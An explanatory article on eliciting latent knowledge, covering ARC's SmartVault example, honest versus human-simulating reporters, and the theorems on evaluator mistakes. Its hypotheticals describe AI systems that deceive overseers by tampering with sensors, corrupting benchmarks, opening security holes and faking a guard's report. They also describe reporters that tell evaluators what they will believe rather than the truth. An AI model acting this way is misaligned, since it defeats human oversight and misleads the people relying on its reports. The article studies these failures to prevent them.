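# Eliciting Latent Knowledge and Mechanistic Anomaly Detection

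## A model that knows the camera has been tampered with

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including facts that the people training it cannot check. The knowledge is latent because the system uses it internally but does not state it in any output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example, a vault whose camera may no longer show what is happening inside. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mainly theoretical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed way round the problem in which researchers explain why a model normally produces a good-looking output, then flag any output that arises for a different reason.

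Both ideas concern neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, which is controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. To train a network, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples, and run gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody writes the resulting computation or decides what the activations will represent. Researchers can sometimes learn part of what they represent by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to determine a fact about the input, such as whether a sentence is in French.

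### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera pointing into the room and a vast array of other sensors and actuators, the motors and switches through which it can act on an intruder. The owner can watch the video but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system works them instead:

1. A neural network, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions.
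2. People watch forecast videos and judge how good the outcome looks. A further model learns to predict their judgments.
3. A search goes through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast video gets a high rating. The vault then carries it out.

People can follow some of these action sequences step by step. Many others are far too complicated to follow, so people have to rely on the video alone.

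The search never refers to the diamond itself. It ranks plans by the look of the forecast, so a plan that stops the thief and a plan that lets the thief leave a convincing fake behind can earn the same rating. Scott Alexander (2022), in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, has the thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens, and he warns against reading this as a thief outwitting a machine. The system might be perfectly able to stop the thief. The photograph simply earns as good a rating. (In his telling the pressure comes from training, which reinforces whatever people rated well; in ARC's it comes from the search over plans. The upshot is the same.)

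*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) sketches less cartoonish versions. An AI system meant to design a computing cluster might corrupt the benchmarks its developers use to measure the cluster. Or it might set some configuration files in a way that opens security holes no human reviewer would recognise, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

The obvious remedy is to add more cameras, including cameras that watch other cameras, or to have a guard walk in and look. Christiano and colleagues favour such precautions, but they would rather ask the system what is going on than rely on them. A capable enough planner might find a way around every sensor. In the worst case, it incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report. An owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system is also already in a bad position.

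### Asking the predictor

Asking the predictor makes sense only if it has the relevant information. Suppose a plan ends with a screen in front of the lens, showing a picture of the diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will record from then on. The video now depends on the screen rather than on what happens in the room, so to get the frames right for complicated plans of this kind, the predictor must somehow represent that the screen is there.

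This argument has a gap, because a predictor that had learned only that vault videos nearly always show a diamond would forecast the same frames without representing any screen. A correct forecast is therefore weak evidence by itself that the predictor represents the tampering. The argument also requires that the forecast be correct because something inside the predictor tracks the tampering.

ARC proposes questioning the predictor through a "reporter". A network can have several "heads", or output stages that share the same internal computation. One head turns the predictor's computation into a forecast video. The reporter is a second head, which takes the same activations and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and returns an answer. If the answer is no, the owner rejects the plan without needing to learn how the theft would have worked.

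In the easiest case, a single neuron represents "the diamond is in the room", and researchers can look at its activation directly or find the neuron with a probe. ELK becomes hard when the human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the activations, which a reporter has to learn.

The natural first approach is to train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI controls the actuators, so people can follow everything it does and any tampering is obvious. People label each case, and gradient descent fits the reporter to their labels. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

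### Two reporters

To see how that hope might fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with a very tidy interior, a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows, where an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node carries probabilities for its own values given the values of the nodes that point to it (its parents), and multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

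$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Inference means fixing the values of the observed nodes and working out probabilities for the rest. For example, someone who sees a wet pavement fixes that node and infers that it rained, or perhaps that a street-cleaning lorry passed.

The imagined predictor is a Bayes net with the action sequence at the top and the two parts of the video, before and after the action, at the bottom. The nodes in between can represent anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is present. To make a forecast, it fixes the actions and the first part of the video, infers everything else, and outputs the second part of the video. The person labelling the training data has another Bayes net, whose nodes are human concepts. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the remaining nodes, and answer questions using the relevant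 ones.

Let $z$ be what the predictor has inferred about its own nodes, $h$ the human's nodes, $a$ the actions, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two parts of the video. The direct translator is a reporter that computes each human node as a function of the predictor's nodes, $h_i = f_i(z)$, and uses the result to give the answer a person ought to believe. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions from $z$. It runs the human's own inference on them, $P_{\text{human}}(h \mid v_1, a, v_2)$, and so gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the predicted video.

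ARC illustrates a translating function with the diamond's location. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has one node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The function searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the human's values covers that spot.

If a clumsy thief carries the diamond out in full view, the predictor's nodes represent the diamond as being in the thief's pack, and anyone watching the video would conclude the same. Both reporters answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is in the room. In the plan with the screen, the nodes again represent the diamond as being in the pack, but the predicted video shows it on its pedestal. The direct translator still answers "no", but the human simulator now answers "yes".

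The human simulator accurately models a person's beliefs, but it reports those beliefs when asked what is true. It does not aim to deceive. But the two reporters have identical training loss on the easy cases, and if training produces the simulator, the owner still has the original problem of a search that favours any plan good enough to fool people.

ARC has no general method for constructing the functions $f_i$, and no proof that they always exist. The intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, and that combining the two correspondences gives a translation between the nets. This is much more plausible when the predictor's concepts resemble ours than when they don't (an ontology mismatch).

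### When a wrong answer counts as a failure

A reporter can give a wrong answer because the predictor is mistaken about the world or because the question is vague. Christiano and colleagues therefore count a wrong answer against a training strategy only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. A model counts as understanding the question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. It most plausibly knows that its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but answers that the event did not take place.

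"Knows" is the word that needs work, and the report offers no definition of it. It lists features which, if a case has all of them, make it very hard to deny that the model knew. Paraphrased for the vault:

- The question is about something out in the world, such as where the diamond is, and its meaning is plain both here and in the training examples.
- The answer given and the better answer are far apart, further than uncertainty or loose definitions could explain.
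- The fact in question has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model has everything it needs about how people use the words, and it would answer correctly wherever people could work out the fact for themselves, if doing so lowered its loss.
- The fact matters to the model's task. Had the diamond been elsewhere, different outputs would have scored well.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this tracking is what brings the loss down.
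- In the case at hand, the model's outputs score much better in the real world than they would in a world where its stated answer was true, and the same feature is responsible.

A model knows a fact only if one of its features tracks that fact and lowers the loss by doing so. The lazy predictor doesn't meet this requirement. It predicts a diamond by default, and nothing inside it varies with whether the diamond was stolen, so it has no knowledge of the theft to report.

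The authors say that none of these features is necessary for knowledge and that they cannot test for them in an arbitrary model. People therefore have to judge whether a model knows something. That would be an unreliable basis for research if the cases were close, but in 2021 every proposal the authors knew of failed on cases they considered clear.

The questions are also deliberately simple. When the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ELK strategies, it described the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, meaning those with an unambiguous right answer that the model knows. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs has clearly committed robbery, but ELK research can ignore borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

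A stranger example shows which kinds of tampering a reporter has to reveal. Tiny machines sit in Bob's brain. When Alice asks him for a random number, the machines tip a neuron and he says seven. A reporter can acceptably attribute this to chance, since people have no deeper explanation of such choices. Then Alice asks for the capital of France. This time the machines have replaced the part of the brain that remembers such things, and they produce the word "Paris" themselves. People would explain that answer by saying Bob learned it at school, but here that explanation is false, so a reporter that gives it has failed. People need a reporter that lets them distinguish the ordinary causal story behind an observation from any other story that would produce the same observation.

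Christiano and colleagues think answers this modest may be enough. Keeping people safe is a bit like guarding the diamond, because as long as things go well, whether someone is alive and healthy has a clear answer. People can leave the hard questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. But such answers could miss some kinds of manipulation. If a brilliant marketer picks an advertisement that will change someone's values five years later, there may be no plain fact for a reporter to state at any point along the way. Christiano and colleagues hope to handle that kind of manipulation by other means.

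### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests training strategies on paper, through a game between a builder and a breaker (one researcher can play both). The builder proposes a strategy, and the breaker invents a test case that specifies how the predictor and the humans reason. The builder then describes the reporter that training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can ask for more detail, look for contradictions in the breaker's story, or argue that training would find the good reporter after all. If the story survives these challenges, it is a counterexample and the builder needs a new strategy. Otherwise, the breaker needs a new story. The strategy of training on easy cases fails this test because training might produce the human simulator.

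The breaker has a lot of freedom, but not unlimited freedom. The report sets aside reporters that answer correctly except in 2022, when they say "banana", because ordinary training techniques would probably rule out anything so arbitrary. A breaker's story can also turn out to be impossible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a model that predicts everything by simulating physics at a very low level, then notices that no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But a model that reasons partly at a coarser level, still in terms unfamiliar to people, causes the same problem without the contradiction.

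The game is useful if it produces a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for practical tests. It is also useful if it produces a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of, because that undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible.

### Why demand a worst-case solution

Under these rules, a single coherent counterexample eliminates a strategy, however unlikely the counterexample is. The rules are this strict because a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could work until the systems reach roughly human level and fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. A method that works no matter how the predictor reasons would not have this weakness. Researchers can also try out many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

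An obvious objection is that real networks are nothing like this. No one expects gradient descent to produce a single neat Bayes net, and a strategy that fails only on a hypothetical predictor might work on every predictor people actually build.

Christiano and colleagues accept that a real model will mix heuristics, correlations, deduction and methods nobody has thought of. But they think some of its work will probably still resemble inference in a Bayes net, and that it would be odd for a strategy to fail on a tidy Bayes net and succeed on a messier model. Christiano adds, in *My research methodology*, that he has seen no alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated. A bigger and messier model is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to have every part easy to understand. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does allow that messiness could delay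 a method's failure. As a caricature, a method that works on tidy nets of up to $10^9$ parameters might work on realistic models of up to $10^{12}$.

This seems a fair defence of using idealised cases to rule out strategies that are meant to always work. It leaves open whether training on easy cases fails for the networks people actually train, and the authors themselves find it plausible at first sight that such training would produce an honest reporter. Experiments are a better guide to that question. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets around three realistic difficulties for methods that steer models on tasks beyond human supervision, including methods that generalise from easy cases to hard ones. No technique they tried performed reliably well across the three. This makes the objection somewhat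 less reassuring, although poor performance is not yet evidence that a model has become a human simulator.

Christiano himself thinks the objector could well be right. In 2021 he gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case. He tentatively gave the same chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he guesses that existing alignment methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He presents ARC's research as a backup plan for that case, and gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

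## Why correct labels do not single out the honest reporter

Training a reporter on easy cases is the baseline that later proposals try to improve on. Christiano described a version of it before the ELK report, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. In that version, one AI learns both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. If it buys a stock because it predicts a merger, and predicts the merger because executives have been in talks for a month, its owner wants to hear about both. People write the training answers, but only for questions they can answer reliably.

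For the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues spell out the training loop:

1. Take a recorded episode, made up of the video before the vault acted, the actions, and the video afterwards.
2. A person who has seen the episode asks a question that they think has an unambiguous answer.
3. The predictor processes the same episode, and the reporter receives the resulting activations along with the question.
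4. The reporter answers, and the person's judgment of the answer sets the loss, which is zero for a good answer.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the reporter's weights to lower the loss, and the loop starts again.

If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing, the average loss of a reporter $R$ over $N$ questions is

$$L(R)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[R(q_i,z_i)\neq y_i\right]$$

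Here $q_i$ is a question, $z_i$ the predictor's activations, and $y_i$ the person's label. The bracketed term is 1 when the answer differs from the label and 0 otherwise. The formula has no term for the diamond itself.

The hope is that honest translation is natural for the reporter to learn. The predictor already represents what is going on, so putting that into words might be the simplest way to get the answers right. After seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of those optimistic about alignment were counting on something like this.

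If every label is correct, the labels are both true and what a person concluded from the video, so the direct translator and the human simulator both match all of them. Both have zero loss, and the data do not favor either one during gradient descent.

More data of the same kind doesn't help separate the two reporters. They give different answers only on episodes that would fool a viewer. Step 2 keeps the labels correct by leaving out those episodes, which nobody can label reliably.

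Something similar happens in real networks. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on very easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder tasks. One task was to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. With a 70-billion-parameter language model, the probe reached an AUROC of 87%. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, so 50% is guessing.) With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe reached only 67%, although another method reached 75% with the same model.

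The probe did worse on statements by politicians and other public figures. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the probe's answers agreed more with the statement's political leaning than with its accuracy. Comparisons between numbers have no political leaning, so training on those easy labels could not have taught the probe to track accuracy rather than leaning. This failure differs from human simulation, but both arise because correct labels fit more than one rule.

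### Ten bad labels

Label errors break the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator in favour of the human simulator. In an invented example, 1,000 clips from the vault are each paired with the question "Is the diamond in the room?" If the labellers make no mistakes, both reporters match all 1,000 labels.

Now suppose that in ten of the clips a thief swaps the diamond for cut glass while a trolley blocks the view. The glass looks like the diamond, so the labellers answer "yes" all ten times. The predictor represents the glass as glass, so the direct translator answers "no" for those clips and matches only 990 labels. The human simulator repeats the labellers' mistake and matches all 1,000. The translator is right about the diamond in all 1,000 clips and the simulator in only 990, but the loss depends only on the labels.

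Suppose instead that the ten errors are random misclicks. Nothing in the clips predicts them, so neither reporter can reproduce them, and both again fit the labels equally well.

| Labels on the 1,000 clips | Direct translator: matches (loss) | Human simulator: matches (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 (0) | 1,000 (0) |
| Ten wrong, all from the glass trick | 990 (0.01) | 1,000 (0) |
| Ten wrong at random | 990 (0.01) | 990 (0.01) |

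A labelling error therefore favours the simulator only if a network can learn to predict when people will make it. Even when every label is correct, a network can learn about the labeller from them. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that a true answer can usually be worded in many ways, and that a network trained to reproduce the human's wording needs a fairly good model of how that person thinks.

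Such copying has been observed in practice. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models trained on human labels imitated people's mistakes, and other work in which training on human ratings made models more convincing but not more accurate.

Christiano and colleagues still treat label errors as the lesser problem. Even perfect labels would leave the tie in place, so a solution has to favour the honest reporter for some other reason, and a solution that does so can tolerate a few errors. In the example with the glass, a training method that gave the simulator an extra penalty of 0.02 for the way it computes its answers would still select the translator, despite the ten bad labels. The possible size of this margin is hard to estimate before anyone has such a method. As a rough guide, if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the honest reporter, training can clearly tolerate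 an error rate well below one in 10,000.

They also suggest ways to keep errors within the margin:

- The loss could penalise an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than some alternative answer. This would also deal with the wording problem, because an honest answer in unusual words would cost nothing.
- A second AI could point out ways in which a label might be wrong. It does no harm if this often leaves people too unsure to give a label, provided that enough confident labels remain.
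- Developers could look for the few examples that have the most influence on how the reporter answers confusing questions, then check those labels again or throw them out. In the invented example, this might turn up the ten clips with the glass.

These measures might get the labels back to perfect. The reporters would then be level again, which is where the problem started.

### The weather reporter

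*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument above about two imagined reporters into definitions and theorems, using causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net with decision and utility nodes added to the ordinary "chance" nodes, which stand for facts about the environment. A decision node stands for a choice made by an agent, here the AI, and the arrows into it come from whatever the agent can see when it chooses. A utility node holds the score that training tries to raise. The diagram gives probabilities for everything except the decisions. Those probabilities come from the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing given what it sees.

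The running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report with measurements of temperature ($M_1$), rainfall ($M_2$) and wind speed ($M_3$). In the diagram, arrows run from these measurements and the question $Q$ to the AI's answer $D$. Another node, $Y$, represents whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so arrows run from $Y$ to them. No arrow runs from $Y$ to $D$ because the report has no entry for sunshine.

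There is also no arrow from $Y$ to the utility node $U$. The developers who score the answers see the same reports as the AI. They can award a point for correctly stating the measured temperature, but they have no way to check an answer about sunshine.

Friedl and colleagues call a variable observable at a decision if an arrow runs from it directly into that decision, and latent otherwise. A variable can therefore be latent for one party and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in September 1846. In ELK, "latent" means latent for whoever is asking the questions. The AI might know the variable's value because it has an extra sensor or because it makes better use of the same data. For example, a drone and its operator can both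 receive a laser scan of the surroundings that only the drone can interpret.

The diagram also represents changes in conditions. The reports might start coming from a hotter country, or the station's wind gauge might jam and show "no wind" every day. Each change gives a new distribution, and an agent is *robustly capable* if it uses the best possible policy under all of them. If the developers check answers about wind against a second station, a robustly capable agent that learns of the jam will stop repeating "no wind" and instead estimate the wind from the other measurements.

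### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true model of the environment, $\mathcal{M}^*$, from the agent's own model of it, $\mathcal{M}^A$. An answer $D=y$ to a question about $Y$ is *truthful* if $Y=y$ in the actual environment. It is *honest* if $y$ is the most probable value under the agent's own model, given what the agent observes:

$$y\in\arg\max_{y'}\,P_A(y'\mid o)$$

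Here $P_A$ is probability according to $\mathcal{M}^A$, and $o$ is what the agent observes, meaning the values of the nodes that point into the decision. The right-hand side is the value $y'$ of $Y$ with the highest probability. An honest weather reporter that gives sunshine a probability of 60% answers that the sun was shining, and doesn't have to mention the 60%.

A football referee can be honest without being truthful. Suppose he can't see whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they get it wrong and he repeats their call, he gives his best guess and the guess is false. Or suppose the linesmen are always right, but he wrongly thinks someone has bribed them. If he overrules a correct call for that reason, he is again honest and wrong. (A referee who distrusted his linesmen but followed their correct call to avoid an argument would be truthful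 and dishonest.)

The first referee goes wrong because of too little information, and the second because of a bad model of the world. The paper's Theorem 4.1 states that without these two problems, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. This is because, if the agent's observations determine the value of $Y$, its best guess is always correct above some threshold of capability.

The proof uses an earlier result by Richens and Everitt. If an agent's expected score is always within $\delta$ of the best possible, whatever the change in conditions, then the probabilities in the agent's model differ from the true ones by at most an amount proportional to $\delta$. When the observations determine $Y$, the true model gives the correct value a probability of 1, so the agent's model gives it a probability close to 1 if $\delta$ is small. If that probability is above one half, the correct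 value is the most probable one, and an honest agent reports it.

The theorem requires observations that leave no doubt, so it does not cover even the referee with 99% reliable linesmen. It also covers only "almost all" diagrams with one decision node and one utility node. In those diagrams, the best policy must depend on the state of the world, and the answer must not affect the score by changing anything else in the environment.

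A simpler argument also applies to the referee. If an infallible video review checks every call after the match and he earns a point for each correct one, he does best by making the call he thinks is most likely to be correct. Rewarding correct answers therefore encourages honesty even when the truth is uncertain, as long as whoever gives the rewards is never wrong.

ELK needs more than a well-designed reward. Scoring rules can make it best for forecasters to state their real probabilities, and a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid makes it best for bidders to bid what the object is worth to them. But these schemes work because the incentive applies every time. A deployed AI gets no reward for an honest answer, so training has to produce an agent that stays honest without one.

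### When the evaluator makes mistakes

To study training, Friedl and colleagues add a node $E$ for the answer the evaluator judges to be correct. The agent scores 1 if its own answer matches $E$ and 0 if it doesn't. Because the evaluator could be a person or any other mechanism, they use the term "evaluation simulator" where ARC uses "human simulator".

The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, given what the agent observes, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. The ten clips with the glass fit this definition. Random slips don't, and neither do the errors of a tired labeller who gets 5% of clips wrong late at night, because the most probable label on each of those clips is still the true one.

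According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. When the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth, giving the verdict earns a higher expected score, so a robustly capable agent, which does whatever scores best, gives the verdict. By Richens and Everitt's result, the agent also has an accurate model of the world, so its own best guess is the truth. Its answer therefore differs from its best guess, which is what dishonesty means here.

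The word "every" depends heavily on the definition of robust capability. In the invented example, the direct translator doesn't qualify because it matches 990 labels when it could have matched 1,000. A training run that stopped at 99% agreement could still produce it. The theorem is therefore compatible with ARC's margin of error, in which some other advantage outweighs a small loss on the labels.

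Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The agent might learn to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Nobody can tell which it has learned until it is given code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

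The theorem shows that a training strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the evaluator would make mistakes under at least one set of conditions outside training, and if the strategy is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents.

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator's verdict. The verdict is never mistaken in training, so the same policies are best for both goals. An agent that always pursues the second goal gets a perfect training score, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. Where the evaluator is mistaken, this agent repeats the mistake. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays as competent as before but turns out to have been pursuing something other than what its developers wanted.

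### How much the impossibility result rules out

The paper's title and abstract claim more than Theorem 5.2 proves. The abstract says that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, but the theorem covers only indifferent strategies. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, its training algorithm may output either of them. If a strategy is indifferent between all the agents with a perfect training score, and the evaluation simulator is one of them, it follows almost immediately that the strategy cannot guarantee an honest agent. The theorem is best read as a precise version of ARC's counterexample that shows exactly which assumption a solution has to break.

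It also gives no probabilities. Training "may" produce the simulator whether that happens once in a million runs or nearly every time. This possibility is enough to defeat a strategy in ARC's worst-case game, but a developer can learn little from it about a particular network.

The theorems also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address ontology mismatch. This makes little difference to the negative results, since training can go wrong even when everyone shares the same concepts. The positive result depends more on the assumption. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponds to the variable in the question.

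One way to get around the theorem is inductive bias, a training method's tendency to find some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Gradient descent on a given network has such a bias, and the optimists may be right that it favours honest translation. But it could instead favour simulating people. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* raises the possibility that an AI whose job involves predicting people already contains the machinery for simulating them, but would need new machinery to translate its own concepts into human language. Christiano and colleagues add that blocking the reporter's access to the existing machinery might not be enough, because learning to model people from scratch could still be simpler than learning to translate.

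Developers could also create a bias deliberately by adding a regulariser, a term in the loss that penalises the reporter for the computation it uses. This helps only if the honest reporter uses less computation than the other reporter.

Developers could also score how the reporter arrives at its answers. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training but arrive at them differently, so such a score could separate them even if no training clip fools people. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network's internal computations mean, could supply this kind of feedback. However, developers would have to recognise the agent's beliefs inside the network, and those beliefs may not take a form that people can read.

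## Improving the labels

Correct labels for clips that would fool any viewer would break the tie between the two reporters in favour of the direct translator. To produce those labels, developers would need some way other than watching the video to know what had happened. Christiano and colleagues try three ways of getting such labels and, for each, describe a reporter that defeats it.

### The operator labels the clip

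A trusted operator controls the vault's actuators by hand and tries to fool a colleague who sees only the video and the list of actions. The operator watches the first part of the video, thinks of a way to tamper with the camera, chooses actions to do it, and then labels the clip.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. The colleague checks the same actions for signs of 12, 17 and 90, finds none, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the colleague gives the same wrong answer, which increases its loss. The direct translator reports the tampering if the predictor has detected it. Occasionally, an operator may invent a trick that even the predictor does not detect, and then the translator is marked wrong too.

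However, the operator and the colleague share concepts. If the operator had explained the plan, the colleague would have understood it. A reporter could therefore stick to human concepts but search them more carefully than any single viewer, checking for all hundred vulnerabilities until it finds number 9. But an exhaustive search isn't always feasible. A person who encrypts a message knows what it says, while an equally clever viewer might need an exponentially long time to recover it. So the bad reporter in this counterexample does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net.

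That is good enough for the operator's labels. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor has identified the vulnerability, a reporter making a similar effort can identify it too. The reporter misses the vulnerability only when the predictor does, and in those cases the direct translator is also wrong, so the two reporters again do equally well.

The direct translator and the careful simulator give different answers once the AI exploits something that no human concept covers. For example, the vault might use a property of transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The direct translator reports the corruption because the predictor represents it. The careful simulator cannot represent such an event in its model, so it answers that the diamond is safe. Operators can't supply labels for attacks like this. An operator might take the right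 actions by accident, but would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching.

### AI assistants extend what people understand

People who lack the concepts may be able to acquire them. People already revise their picture of the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", and AI assistants could make this much faster. The assistants might mislead people, and several proposals try to prevent this by training AI only on tasks that people can keep splitting until a person can check the smallest parts directly. Christiano and colleagues assume that some method of this kind works, because Christiano thinks the most severe difficulties remain even then.

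With this help, an operator could learn the relevant facts about transistors, plan an attack that corrupts the memory, and label the clip correctly. A reporter confined to the old human concepts would get that label wrong, no matter how thoroughly it searched.

The counterexample this time concerns how much computing is needed. Gradient descent keeps any adjustment that improves the forecasts, whether or not anyone could explain it, while science proceeds by changes that people understand. There is no obvious reason for the two to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more computing to train. Biologists might end up relying on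 networks they understood nothing about except that the predictions were good.

ARC wants a solution that needs only a little more computing than the unsafe system it replaces, because otherwise developers have an economic reason to do without it. Within that limit, the assistants may manage to teach people only part of what the predictor knows. The bad reporter then does its best inference in the best model of the world that people could come to understand within the same limit. It matches every label but misses any tampering that depends on what the assistants couldn't teach.

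This counterexample is more tentative than the last one, since it depends on a comparison of efficiency that nobody has made. A builder could defeat it by showing that assisted people can learn anything gradient descent can learn, about as efficiently. Christiano and colleagues say only that they don't see how to show this. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) mentions two other ways the counterexample could fail. By this stage, the simulator has to imitate people whose AI helpers were trained by people with AI helpers, and so on. It might be too slow or complicated for training to prefer, or it might answer every question correctly. Either would be good news, but establishing it would require a new argument.

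### People adopt the best-predicting model

If gradient descent is so good at finding knowledge, people might use it to improve their own model of the world. Imitative generalisation is a speculative proposal for doing that. In outline:

1. Take the space of changes that people could make to their model of the world, and call one such change $z$.
2. Train a network to predict how people, with AI help, would make forecasts if they adopted $z$.
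3. Search for the $z$ that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible.

One way to write the search is

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_i\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)\Big]$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how probable people find the change $z$ before they see any data. $P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$ is the probability they would give the actual outcome $y_i$ in situation $x_i$ after adopting the change. The sum rewards good forecasts, and the first term adds human common sense.

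People's common sense helps the search choose between rules that fit the labels equally well. Suppose every husky in a labelled set of dog photographs is standing on snow. The rules "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf" and "a husky is any dog above a lot of white pixels" then fit the labels equally well, and a network trained directly on the photographs might learn either. People find the first rule far more plausible, so the search picks it, and people can then use it to recognise a husky on grass.

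In the vault, people would adopt $z^*$, use it to operate the actuators, and label the resulting clips. In principle, this addresses the problem of limited resources, because the search looks for the best model that optimisation can find within the computing budget, and that model may be much better than the best one science could reach on the same budget. Labels based on it could expose mistakes by the reporter from the previous counterexample.

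The hope is that $z^*$ adds to what people know without changing what they already know. They would learn about transistors and still mean the same thing by "diamond" and "robber". But in the worst case, the best-predicting model has no node for diamonds or robbers. Alternatively, the nodes could remain but stand for something different, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted such a model could predict the video very well and still be unable to label anything else.

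Christiano and colleagues compare this to a case where aliens simulating our universe give us its source code, a computer to run it on, and a program that turns the results into video. Working out the laws in that code from scratch might take tens of thousands of years. Finding ourselves in the running simulation might take only a few, and the correct match between its parts and everyday things might be obvious once someone found it. That is a reason for hope, but developers still need to say how people would recognise the right match for any given model. Until they can, they are labelling clips and searching for a reporter that fits the labels, which could again produce a human simulator.

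### When the concepts don't line up

An ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world, and imitative generalisation fails because of a mismatch between the predictor's ontology and the human's. Ontology identification is the task of finding the right correspondence between a predictor's model and a human one, in the special case where the predictor works by inference in a probabilistic model. Christiano and colleagues credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, with working on the problem long before they did.

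Some mismatches are easy to bridge, such as that between a grid of positions and the human concept of where the diamond is. The mismatch is deeper if people think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI represents only atoms in empty space. Christiano and colleagues find this example helpful but don't expect it to happen. If it did, it might be one of the easier cases, since scientists who track how atoms make up rigid bodies and fluids could do better than gradient descent.

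The AI's concepts could also be at a higher level than ours. It might predict the distant future from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual wants or believes. In theory, someone could work out what those principles imply about a particular person. But the AI would also be good at predicting what that person says, and a reporter could learn to use those predictions instead.

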